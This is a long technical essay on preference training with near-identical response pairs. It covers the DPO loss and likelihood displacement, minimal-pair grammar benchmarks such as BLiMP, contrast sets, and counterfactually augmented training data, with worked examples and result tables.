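# Near-identical preference pairs: do they teach the intended distinction or token-level artifacts?

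## What a preference pair tells a model

Preference training is a stage in building a language model that uses comparisons as data. Each prompt has two responses, and a person or another model has picked the better one, called the chosen response. The other is called the rejected response. Usually the two are separate answers that differ in dozens of ways. In a minimal contrast pair, they are identical except for a small edit that changes one property. For example, the prompt "Where does the Danube end?" could have the chosen response "The Danube flows into the Black Sea." and the rejected response "The Danube flows into the Red Sea."

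Someone reading this pair would take it as a correction about geography. That is the intended distinction, the property the pair's writer wants to teach. But a model could fit the pair just as well by making "Black" more likely than "Red" after the words "flows into the". Such a model might still rank "It reaches the sea in Egypt" above "It reaches the sea in Romania". A token-level artifact is a preference for particular words that does not carry over to other wordings of the same content, and we cannot distinguish it from the intended distinction using the training pair alone.

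Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists three methods that developers apply after a model's initial training on large amounts of text: imitation of example answers, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style and hard-to-quantify preferences. Pairs that differ only by a one-word factual correction are therefore atypical, but that single difference makes them convenient to study.

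### Tokens, log-probability and gradients

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole response is the product of these:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{k} \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_k$ its $k$th token, $y_{<k}$ the tokens before it, and $\theta$ the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers). Products of many probabilities are tiny, so researchers take the natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and more negative values mean lower probabilities.

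Suppose the chosen response is "The Danube flows into the Black Sea." and the rejected response has "Red" in place of "Black". A model gives the words "The Danube flows into the" a combined probability of 0.04. In the chosen response, it then gives "Black" 0.5 and "Sea." 0.92, so the whole response has probability 0.018 and log-probability −4.0. In the rejected response, it gives "Red" 0.2 and "Sea." 0.84, so the whole response has probability 0.0067 and log-probability −5.0. The shared prefix, the identical tokens before the difference, contributes −3.2 to both log-probabilities. The shared suffix, "Sea.", has a different probability in each response because the model computes it from a different context.

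Training changes $\theta$ in small steps. The gradient of a quantity lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the quantity changes as that parameter increases. Adding a small multiple of the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to $\theta$ makes $y$ more probable, and subtracting a small multiple of the gradient of a loss reduces the loss. The same parameters are used for every token and every prompt, so a step that makes one response more probable also changes the probabilities of others.

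### From comparisons to a loss

To train on comparisons one needs a formula that connects them to scores. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and has the same form as chess ratings. It gives each response a reward $r$ and sets the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ at

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

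where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of one unit gives 73%. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to both rewards changes nothing.

In the older procedure, developers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, with $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. They then use reinforcement learning to push the language model toward high rewards, with a penalty for drifting from a reference model, the frozen copy of the model from before preference training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. For any reward $r$, the model that best trades reward against the penalty has a closed form:

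$$\log \pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} + \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) - \log Z(x)$$

The constant $\beta > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another. Putting the remainder into the Bradley–Terry formula yields the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO, for one pair:

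$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)$$

Here $\Delta_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$ is the change in the chosen response's log-probability since training began, and $\Delta_l$ is the same change for the rejected response. Each response's implicit reward is $\beta$ times its change, and the margin is the difference between the two implicit rewards. Each training step adds a multiple of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ to the parameters, and the multiple is larger when the rejected response has the higher implicit reward.

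For the Danube pair, take $\beta = 0.1$, the value in the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model whose developers ran DPO on more than 100,000 pairs. At the start the trained model equals the reference model, so both changes are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. Now let the chosen response rise from −4.0 to −3.0 and the rejected one fall from −5.0 to −6.0. The margin is $0.1 \times (1.0 + 1.0) = 0.2$, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.2) = 0.598$. Other outcomes give exactly the same loss:

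| Outcome | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −4.0 | −5.0 | 0.693 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | −3.0 | −6.0 | 0.598 |
| Both fall | −6.0 | −9.0 | 0.598 |
| Both rise | −1.0 | −4.0 | 0.598 |

If both log-probabilities fall, the correct answer ends up about seven times less probable than before training, and if both rise, the wrong answer becomes almost three times more probable. Either can happen because the loss constrains only the margin between them. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, observed both patterns in training on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. The margin grew while the two log-probabilities rose together in one case and fell together in another. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement"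 for a fall in the chosen responses' probability while the loss improves.

In near-identical pairs especially, the two responses contribute unequally to lowering the loss. To bring the loss on the Danube pair down to 0.1, the gap between the two log-probabilities has to widen by about 22.5. Changes in the log-probability of the shared prefix cancel out. The rest of the chosen response, "Black Sea.", can gain at most 0.8 before it reaches certainty, so nearly all of the widening would have to come from making "Red Sea." less probable.

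### Explicit and implicit reward

The separate reward model in the older procedure is an explicit reward model. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares explicit and implicit reward models. An explicit reward model computes a vector $h_{x,y}$, the hidden representation, from the prompt and the complete response, then applies a linear layer $u$ to get a score, $r(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle$. Any language model is an implicit reward model when $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ is used to score responses. Both kinds can start from the same network and train on the same pairs with the same loss.

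The explicit score depends on the response's words only through one vector. Such vectors tend to encode meaning, so two paraphrases can have similar vectors. The implicit reward, by contrast, is a sum of log-ratios for the specific tokens in the response, so a learned preference for "Black" over "Red" affects it directly, whether or not the model has learned anything about rivers.

### The case for near-identical pairs, and the worry

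If the chosen response is more accurate, but also longer, friendlier and full of bullet points, the label does not identify which of these differences led to the preference. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, describe this as a credit assignment problem. Some differences between two responses are irrelevant to the preference, and pairs that differ in fewer ways contain fewer of these spurious differences. The researchers therefore had a stronger model revise existing answers instead of picking between independent ones.

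D'Oosterlinck and colleagues measured closeness in two ways. Edit distance (or Levenshtein distance) is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct tokens that both texts contain, divided by the number that appear in either. If each word and the full stop counts as a token, the Danube responses have an edit distance of 1 and a Jaccard similarity of 7/9. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues computed edit distance over characters, which gives 5 for the same pair, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

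*Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on an openly documented model family, reports gains from DPO only when the two responses contrasted strongly. The developers deliberately lowered the quality of rejected responses to get that contrast. This finding is compatible with the argument for minimal pairs because the contrast is in quality, whereas edit distance measures wording. Changing one word can make an answer wrong, while a complete rewrite can leave its quality unchanged. The Danube pair differs greatly in correctness but very little in text, as a minimal pair should.

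DPO has one label per pair and sums over all tokens, so its training signal may not fall on the tokens that make one response better. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, point out that a rejected response is rarely wrong throughout. A solution with one bad operand may contain much correct arithmetic, and the loss penalizes all of it. In a near-identical pair, almost none of the rejected response's tokens are wrong. *TAB-PO* (2026) shows that the two responses' contributions to the gradient cancel exactly before the first difference. After it, they may not cancel even where the tokens match, because the contexts differ. So part of DPO's update can go to the word "Sea", which has no bearing on which answer is right.

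Measurements on ordinary pairs, whose responses are not near-identical, suggest how unevenly the signal is spread across tokens. *ConfPO* (2025) reports that gradient size varies greatly from token to token, with a long tail of large values, though its plot is based on ten sampled sentences. In *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that 69 token types, mostly function words and punctuation, made up 55.1% of all response tokens in HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences, and 85.9% of the tokens that the two responses in a pair shared. They also tested how often an existing reward model's rankings agreed with the human labels. Agreement was 67.8% on complete responses, 61.4% with the frequent tokens removed, and 51.7% on the frequent tokens alone, which is close to chance. Text with words missing is hard to score, so the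 absolute figures mean little, but the gap between the last two is informative.

Common words can change a sentence's meaning. The frequent types that Saini and colleagues list include "on" and "by", which are the only difference between "Pay on Friday" and "Pay by Friday".

### Four tests of what the model learned

A falling loss shows that the margin grew on the training pairs. Finding out what the model learned requires other measurements, which can give conflicting results.

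The usual test is to have the model rank pairs held out from training and count how often it puts the chosen response first. For models trained with DPO, *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two versions of this measure. Reward accuracy compares implicit rewards, which reflect how much each response's log-probability has changed from the reference model. Ranking accuracy compares the probabilities themselves. For example, if the reference model gives a correct answer a log-probability of −6.0 and a wrong one −3.0, and training moves them to −5.5 and −4.5, the pair counts as a success for reward accuracy even though the wrong answer is still 2.7 times as probable. Most of the preference-trained models that Chen and colleagues examined had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common datasets. That figure is hard to interpret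 because longer responses have lower probabilities and chosen responses tend to be longer. Near-identical pairs mostly avoid this problem because their two responses are about the same length.

Held-out pairs often repeat the wording of the training pairs, so a model may do well on them even if it has learned only a token-level artifact. A more direct check is to reword both responses without changing their meaning and see whether the model still ranks them in the same order. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied this and other transformations to a standard benchmark for reward models. When another model paraphrased the items, a conventionally trained explicit reward model lost 5.0 percentage points of accuracy on chat items and 11.8 points on safety items. Automatic paraphrases do not always preserve meaning, so a drop of a few points is weak evidence of an artifact.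 Accuracy well below 50% would be stronger evidence, because it would mean that the learned preference reverses under new wording.

Neither kind of ranking measures what the model writes on its own. In their comparison of explicit and implicit reward models, Razin and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on pairs of routes through a graph, where the chosen route was a Hamiltonian cycle, which visits every point once and returns to the start. As an implicit reward model, it ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, but it generated no correct cycles. This is possible because correct ranking requires only that the chosen response gain probability relative to the rejected one, and both can remain extremely unlikely. Generation therefore needs its own test, such as the share of correct answers among samples or the win rate, which is how often judges prefer the model's output to another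 model's. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rise together early in training, then move in opposite directions once the model has drifted far from the reference model.

The last test is whether the two responses also differ in features that the pair was not supposed to teach, such as length, format or tone. In the mathematics items of the benchmark that Wu and colleagues modified, every chosen answer ends in a boxed formula and every rejected one puts its result under an "Answer" heading. When they swapped the two formats and left the mathematics unchanged, accuracy could drop from above 95% to 73%. Length differences are also common in training data. *Olmo 3* reports that the chosen response was longer in a significant portion of its unfiltered pairs. The two responses in a minimal contrast pair barely differ in such features, but a collection of these pairs can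 still contain a consistent pattern. If the incorrect responses tend to use rarer words than the correct ones, a preference for common words will fit most of the pairs.

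## Minimal pairs as tests: grammar judgments and contrast sets

Linguists used near-identical pairs long before anyone trained a model on them. The words "bat" and "pat" form a minimal pair because they differ in only one sound and have different meanings, so English speakers must treat those two sounds as distinct. The same method works for sentences. "The cats annoy Tim" is grammatical and "The cats annoys Tim" is not, so someone who accepts only the first is responding to the form of the verb.

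### Grammar as a comparison of probabilities

In *BLiMP*, Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) turned this into a test for language models. Their benchmark has 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs. Each set covers one grammatical contrast, and a script generated the sentences by filling linguists' templates with words. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher total probability than the ungrammatical one, so guessing scores 50%.

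"The cats are numerous" and "The cats is numerous" share the prefix "The cats", so its probability cancels out when the two sentences are compared. After that prefix, a model might give "are" a probability of 0.10 and "is" 0.02, then give "numerous" 0.001 after "are" and 0.0002 after "is". The rest of the grammatical sentence would have probability 0.0001 and the rest of the ungrammatical one 0.000004. The model would pass because it makes the grammatical sentence 25 times as likely.

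If the probability of "is" rises to 0.12 and the other numbers stay the same, the model favors the wrong form at the verb. It still passes the full-sentence test by a ratio of about 4, because "numerous" is much more likely after "are". Warstadt and colleagues use this pair to explain why one might compare only the verbs' probabilities after the shared prefix. On average, this method and full-sentence comparison gave similar results. For one model, Transformer-XL, agreement scores were much lower with full sentences, which suggests that the words after the verb often reversed a correct preference.

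The best model in 2019, GPT-2, scored 81.5%. A model based on counts of sequences of up to five words scored 61.2%, and individual people agreed with the labels 88.6% of the time. Newer models do no better by this measure. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) reports an average of 79.7% on the original pairs for seven of them, all without instruction tuning.

### Holding the message fixed

Probability and grammaticality are different things. "He went to the store herself" is ungrammatical, but a model may give it a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store herself" because people write about "he" far more often than about anyone named Cordelia. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, worked out when the comparison is informative. In their model, a writer first picks a message $m$ and then puts it into words, usually grammatically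 ($g=1$) but occasionally with an error ($g=0$). The probability of a string $s$ is then

$$P(s) = \sum_{m}\sum_{g \in \{0,1\}} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m)$$

They assume that each message has exactly one grammatical wording and that errors are rare, with a probability of about $\epsilon$. Almost all of a grammatical sentence's probability then comes from its own message. An ungrammatical sentence $s'$ that is one error away has the same likely message, plus a penalty for the error:

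$$\log P(s) \approx \log P(m), \qquad \log P(s') \approx \log P(m) + \log \epsilon + \log A$$

Here $A$ depends on how many errors are possible and on which other messages might have produced $s'$ through an error. Hu and colleagues treat $A$ as constant across pairs. Subtracting one line from the other removes $\log P(m)$ and leaves the penalty for being ungrammatical.

This works only if the two sentences express the same message. Hu and colleagues therefore define a meaning-matched pair by three conditions: $s$ is the grammatical wording of some message $m$, $s'$ is ungrammatical, and anyone who wrote $s'$ almost certainly meant $m$. Formally, the last condition is $P(m \mid s', g=0) > 1-\delta$ for some small $\delta$. In a minimal pair, $s'$ must also be exactly one error away from $s$.

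Two sentences that differ by a small edit may not express the same message. GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", which differs by one letter. But the ungrammatical sentence could be a slip for "The moon emerges" as easily as for "The moons emerge", and people write about one moon much more often than about several.

Hu and colleagues tested the theory on about 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese. As predicted, the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair rose and fell together, and the gap between them correlated with the gap in people's acceptability ratings. The theory also predicts that probability will separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when they are unpaired, because their messages vary freely. Critics of probability-based tests had taken this poor separation as a sign that probabilities reveal little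 about grammar. Under five ways of scoring English sentences, some of which corrected for length or word frequency, a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time. Within pairs, the models were right about 80% of the time. The difference is small, so pairing removes only some of the other influences on probability.

The two responses in the Danube pair are both grammatical but differ in meaning. Before a model is trained on the pair, the difference in their probabilities partly reflects how often people write about each sea. A preference for "Black" is therefore weaker evidence that the model knows geography than a preference for "annoy" is that it knows grammar.

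### Passing for the wrong reason

A model may pass a minimal-pair test because the correct word is more common. Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, trained BERT, a model that fills in missing words, from scratch on Wikipedia so that they could count how often it had seen each verb form. They had it choose verbs in nonsense sentences where only the subject determined the right form. BERT chose wrongly 2.2% of the time when the right form was at least 16 times as frequent as the wrong one, and 62.5% of the time when the wrong form was at least 16 times as frequent as the right one. As an example of such an imbalance, "combat" was 102 times as frequent as "combats" in the training text, partly because it is also a noun. Retraining with altered verb frequencies confirmed that frequency was a cause of the errors.

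BERT had still learned something general about agreement. Its error rate on subject–verb combinations that never occurred in training was 17.6%, barely above the 15.6% for combinations that did occur.

Rare words matter less when they affect both sentences equally. White and Arase regenerated BLiMP's pairs with common, rare and very rare words. Going from common to very rare words lowered the seven models' accuracy by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. The drop was much larger where the contrast depends on knowing a particular verb. On one set of passives, accuracy fell by 14.1 points. To prefer "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" to the same sentence with "lolled", a model has to know that one can lug a person but not loll one. People also had more trouble with very rare words in the kinds of pairs where the models' accuracy fell, so some of the drop comes from the sentences themselves.

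Word position can also be enough to identify the correct sentence. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) wrote simple rules for each of BLiMP's sets without using grammar, and scored 84.35%, higher than GPT-2. In all six subject–verb sets, for instance, the verb agrees with the first noun in the sentence. On Zorro, a similar benchmark with a child's vocabulary, their rules scored 93.97%, and one set required only choosing the sentence whose third-last word is "the". These results show that a high score is possible without grammar, but not that models use such shortcuts, because the rules were tailored to the pairs.

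Wrong labels are a smaller problem. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) examines the 348 BLiMP pairs that had each been judged by about 20 people. For 19 of them, at most half of the judges chose the sentence labeled acceptable. Using a language model to find bad pairs introduced a new bias toward easier pairs. On BLiMP and a similar Quebec French benchmark, the pairs that the paper's main automatic filter flagged but people supported were 18.9 points harder for the ten models under test than the pairs it accepted. Dropping all flagged pairs raised those models' scores by 5.6 points more than dropping random ones. Filtering preference pairs with a model could introduce the same bias.

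A model can also score poorly even when it knows the grammar. In White and Arase's tests, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scored 77.4% before instruction tuning and 58.9% after it. But when they asked the tuned model whether each sentence was acceptable and compared the probabilities of "Yes", it scored 88.3%. Tuning had evidently changed the probabilities of bare sentences without destroying the model's knowledge of grammar. The Llama and Qwen models' scores changed by less than 1.5 points, so the drop is not a general effect of tuning, but it is a reason to be cautious when comparing sentence probabilities before and after preference training.

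Some of these shortcuts stop working if the test includes the opposite case. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) pairs "The farmer near the clerks knows many people" with "The farmers near the clerk know many people", and a model has to choose the right verb in both to pass. A model that always favors "know" fails, and so does one that matches the verb to the nearest noun, but one that matches it to the first noun still passes.

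### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) applied the same reasoning to other language tasks in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. Datasets often contain accidental clues to the right answer. In SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in examples where the sentence does follow. Test items from the same source share this pattern, so a model that relies on these words will do well on the test.

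Gardner and colleagues had experts make small edits to test items. The edits usually changed the correct answer but left the accidental clues in place. For instance, changing "two" to "three" or "chow dogs" to "cats" made a true caption about two chow dogs false. The edited versions of one item form a contrast set. Contrast consistency is the percentage of sets in which the model gets the original and every edited version right.

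They built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested models that were at or near the state of the art at the time, many of them based on BERT or its relatives. Scores on the edited items were 4.6 to 25.7 points lower than on the original tests. Five of the ten are shown here:

| Task (dataset) | Original test | Edited items | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
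| Stance toward a claim (PERSPECTRUM) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Captions for pairs of images (NLVR2) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Reasoning over a passage (DROP) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Attaching prepositional phrases (UD English) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The first two columns use each dataset's own measure, so the rows can't be compared with each other. On the four tests that people also took, they scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited items, so greater difficulty explains only part of the models' drop.

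The model's errors on film reviews seem to come from missing the effect of the edit. Each set had one original and one edited review, with opposite labels. The error rates on the two kinds of review, 6.2% and 15.8%, add up to almost exactly the 22.2% of sets that contained an error, so the model hardly ever got both reviews in a set wrong. When it made an error, it almost always gave both reviews the same label.

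The grammatical parser had a similar problem. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase modifies "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it modifies "demanded". The parser based its answer mostly on the words "demanded talks with" and rarely changed it when the rest of the phrase changed.

Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. Failure shows that a model answers wrongly near the original item, but a model that passes may still fail on other small edits to that item, because experts can write only a few of the possible ones.

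### When writing improves and test scores do not

Razin and colleagues' route-finding model could rank pairs almost perfectly without generating a single correct answer. Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, found roughly the reverse. They trained small language models on up to 10 million words of speech addressed to children, then used reinforcement learning to reward sentences likely to get a particular response from caregivers. One reward, structural alignment, was based on how much of a child's sentence structure the adult reuses, as when "I eat" gets the reply "Mommy eats too". Others were based on clarification requests, staying with the child's topic, and warmth.

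The reward based on structural alignment raised the estimated probability that a generated sentence was grammatical the most, by 7.7 percentage points for models that had seen 1 million words and 6.0 points for those that had seen 10 million. The reward based on clarification requests raised it by 5.0 and 3.1 points, respectively. Rewards for topic and warmth lowered it. None of these rewards reliably improved scores on BLiMP or Zorro.

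As a check, Liu and colleagues also trained a reward model directly on the sentences and labels in BLiMP and Zorro. Using this reward improved both the generated sentences and the benchmark scores. The benchmark gain shows that this kind of training can change the scores, but it is not evidence of general learning, since the reward came from the benchmarks.

Liu and colleagues leave open what explains the null result, but there are at least two possibilities. The models may produce safe patterns more often without having learned any new grammar, which would fit samples after structural-alignment training such as "he is a turtle" and "i am a monkey". Or they may have learned to avoid errors that the benchmarks barely cover, because BLiMP and Zorro focus on classic syntax topics that overlap only partly with the mistakes children make.

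### From test pair to training pair

If a model has not been trained on a test pair or others like it, a pass is evidence about what it learned elsewhere, provided that the test rules out explanations such as word frequency. After training on the pair, a pass no longer provides that evidence, because the model could learn to prefer "The cats annoy Tim" just by making "annoys" less probable after every subject. Gardner and colleagues kept contrast sets out of training because a model could also learn new shortcuts from the edits themselves. Other researchers have deliberately trained on edited examples.

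Training on minimal pairs can teach more than the particular words in them. In *An Analysis of the Utility of Explicit Negative Examples*, Noji and Takamura (2020) made incorrect versions of Wikipedia sentences by switching verbs between singular and plural. They trained a recurrent language model to keep a margin between the log-probabilities of the right and wrong verbs, which worked better than a margin between whole sentences. Accuracy did not drop much when they made no incorrect versions of the tested verbs, so the model had learned something about agreement that carried over to other verbs.

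Two features of their training probably helped. They switched verbs in both directions, "is" to "are" and "are" to "is", so a fixed preference for one form could not minimize the loss. Unlike the DPO loss, theirs also kept the ordinary next-word term, which penalizes any fall in the correct word's probability.

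## Edited film reviews and inference examples as training data

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) trained classifiers on examples that people had edited just enough to change the correct label. A classifier trained on ordinary film reviews tends to learn that "horror" goes with bad reviews and "romantic" with good ones, though neither word is an opinion. If an editor turns a negative horror review into a positive one and keeps the word "horror", the word appears once with each label and no longer predicts either. Researchers call the originals and edits together counterfactually augmented data.

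### What the editors did

Kaushik and colleagues hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to rewrite 2,440 IMDb reviews so that the opposite label fit. The workers had to keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. Some swapped adjectives, some put scare quotes around praise, and one changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10". Two workers revised each review, and the positions they changed had an average Jaccard similarity of only 25.5%, so there were evidently many ways to reverse the same review. The final dataset kept one of the two versions.

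The other task was inference on items from SNLI. Each item has a premise, such as "Students are inside of a lecture hall", and a hypothesis, such as "Students are indoors". The label is entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if it conflicts with the premise, and neutral otherwise. Changing the hypothesis to "Students are on the soccer field" turns this entailment into a contradiction. For each of the two other labels, workers wrote one revision that changed only the hypothesis and one that changed only the premise, so every original produced four new items. The training set had 1,666 originals and 6,664 revisions, about 8,300 items.

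### Better transfer for reviews

The table gives accuracy on reviews for two of the five kinds of classifier that Kaushik and colleagues trained. The linear model is a support vector machine, which adds up a weight for each word.

| Training reviews | Linear, original test | Linear, revised test | BERT, original test | BERT, revised test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
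| 1,700 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 3,400, half of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

A linear model trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on revised ones. BERT's score dropped much less, perhaps because it had already been pretrained on a great deal of other text. Training on a mix of originals and revisions lowered both models' scores on the original test by less than two points, compared with training on the same number of originals alone.

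The high scores on revised reviews are weaker evidence than they look, because the same pool of workers wrote the revised training and test reviews under the same instructions. A BERT model trained to tell revised reviews from originals was right 77.3% of the time, so the editing left detectable traces. Text from other sources is a better test. Training on the mixed set beat training on an equal number of originals in 14 of 15 comparisons on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp.

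A follow-up paper, *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020), replaced words in the original training reviews with random ones. Randomizing the words that editors had changed lowered a linear model's score by about 11 points on IMDb and 28.7 on Yelp. Randomizing the words they had left alone lowered it by about 10 points on IMDb but raised it by 1.5 on Yelp. The edited words seem to carry the evidence that also works on other datasets. The contrast was weaker for BERT, which lost 31.4 points on Yelp with the edited words randomized and 13.6 with the unedited words randomized. Either the unedited words also contained useful evidence, or the random words made the reviews harder for BERT to process.

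### No better transfer for inference

On SNLI's own test items, BERT scored 73.5% after training on the mixed set of 8,300 original and revised items, and 77.8% after training on 8,300 originals. On items with revised premises, it scored 64.6% after training on the mixed set and 44.6% after training on originals. The edits also made it harder to answer without reading the premise. A classifier that saw only hypotheses got 60.2% of SNLI's test items right after training on originals, but 44.0% after training on the mixed set.

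Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, checked whether training on edited examples helped on inference items from outside SNLI. They trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with more pretraining, on a mixed set of 8,300 original and edited items, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI items, and on the original items alone. They then tested it on MNLI, which has the same task but takes its premises from ten other sources. Training on the mixed set worked better than training on its originals alone, but no better than training on the same number of ordinary items. Writing an edit takes about as long as writing a new example, so editing had no obvious advantage in time. The mixed set was also more repetitive, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set.

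The edits made the model less robust on one test, which adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. This phrase introduces a "not" but leaves the right answer unchanged. The model trained on the mixed set did worse on this test than the one trained on ordinary items, and worse even than the one trained on the originals alone, without the 6,664 added examples.

### What an edit leaves out

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation. Take a premise about a lady whose two children are eating a pizza. The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from it, and an editor can make the hypothesis a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". Because "two" appears in both versions, the number seems irrelevant to the label, but changing "two" to "three" would also have produced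 a contradiction. A model trained on many verb edits may stop using numbers to predict the label.

The argument starts from ordinary data, where valid features (those that bear on the label) and spurious ones both correlate with the label, so a model relies on both. If an editor changes every valid feature and flips the label, the spurious features stay the same and occur equally often with each label, so the model stops relying on them, as intended. But one change is usually enough to flip the label, and the instructions forbid unnecessary changes. The valid features that the editor didn't change then also occur equally often with each label, so the data doesn't distinguish them from spurious features.

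A small example with two valid features shows the effect. Suppose each film review gives an opinion of the acting, $a$, and of the story, $s$, each either favorable (+1) or unfavorable (−1). The acting opinion matches the overall verdict in 80% of reviews and the story opinion in 90%, independently. A linear model predicts the verdict (also +1 or −1) from $w_a a + w_s s$, with weights that minimize the squared error. An editor then reverses the verdict of every review by rewriting only the acting opinion, so that "a gripping story, superbly acted" becomes "a gripping story, ruined by the acting". In the edited copies, the acting opinion still matches the verdict 80% of the time, but the story opinion matches only 10% of the time because the editor reversed the verdict without changing the story opinion.

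| Training data | Acting matches verdict | Story matches verdict | $w_a$ | $w_s$ | Accuracy on new, unedited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 80% | 90% | 0.28 | 0.67 | 90% |
| Originals and acting edits | 80% | 50% | 0.60 | 0 | 80% |
| Originals, half with acting edits and half with story edits | 65% | 70% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 90% |

When the edits change only the opinion of the acting, the model stops using its best evidence and its score drops ten points. The word "horror" would also match the label only 50% of the time, so nothing in the training data would lead the model to treat a gripping story differently from a horror film. When the training data also includes edits to the opinion of the story, the model uses both opinions again.

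Joshi and He prove a more general version in which spurious features are as strong as valid ones during training and useless afterward. Let $q$ be the edited features' share of the valid signal (the squared length of their mean vector, when all valid features together have length one). They measure error as the average squared distance from an ideal model that uses all the valid features and none of the spurious ones. Without edits, the error is 1/6. With edits, it is

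$$\frac{1-q}{2(1+q)}$$

so edited data is worse than unedited data whenever $q$ is below one half. Joshi and He put the threshold at about 0.77, but one term of their proof omits the correlation between edited and unedited features that comes from their shared label. The conclusion survives the correction, though the range in which edits do harm is narrower.

They then sorted real edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each training set had 1,400 inference items, half of them edits, and the comparison model had 1,400 ordinary SNLI items. The columns show the kind of edit in the test items:

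| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Quantifier changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Word replacements | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

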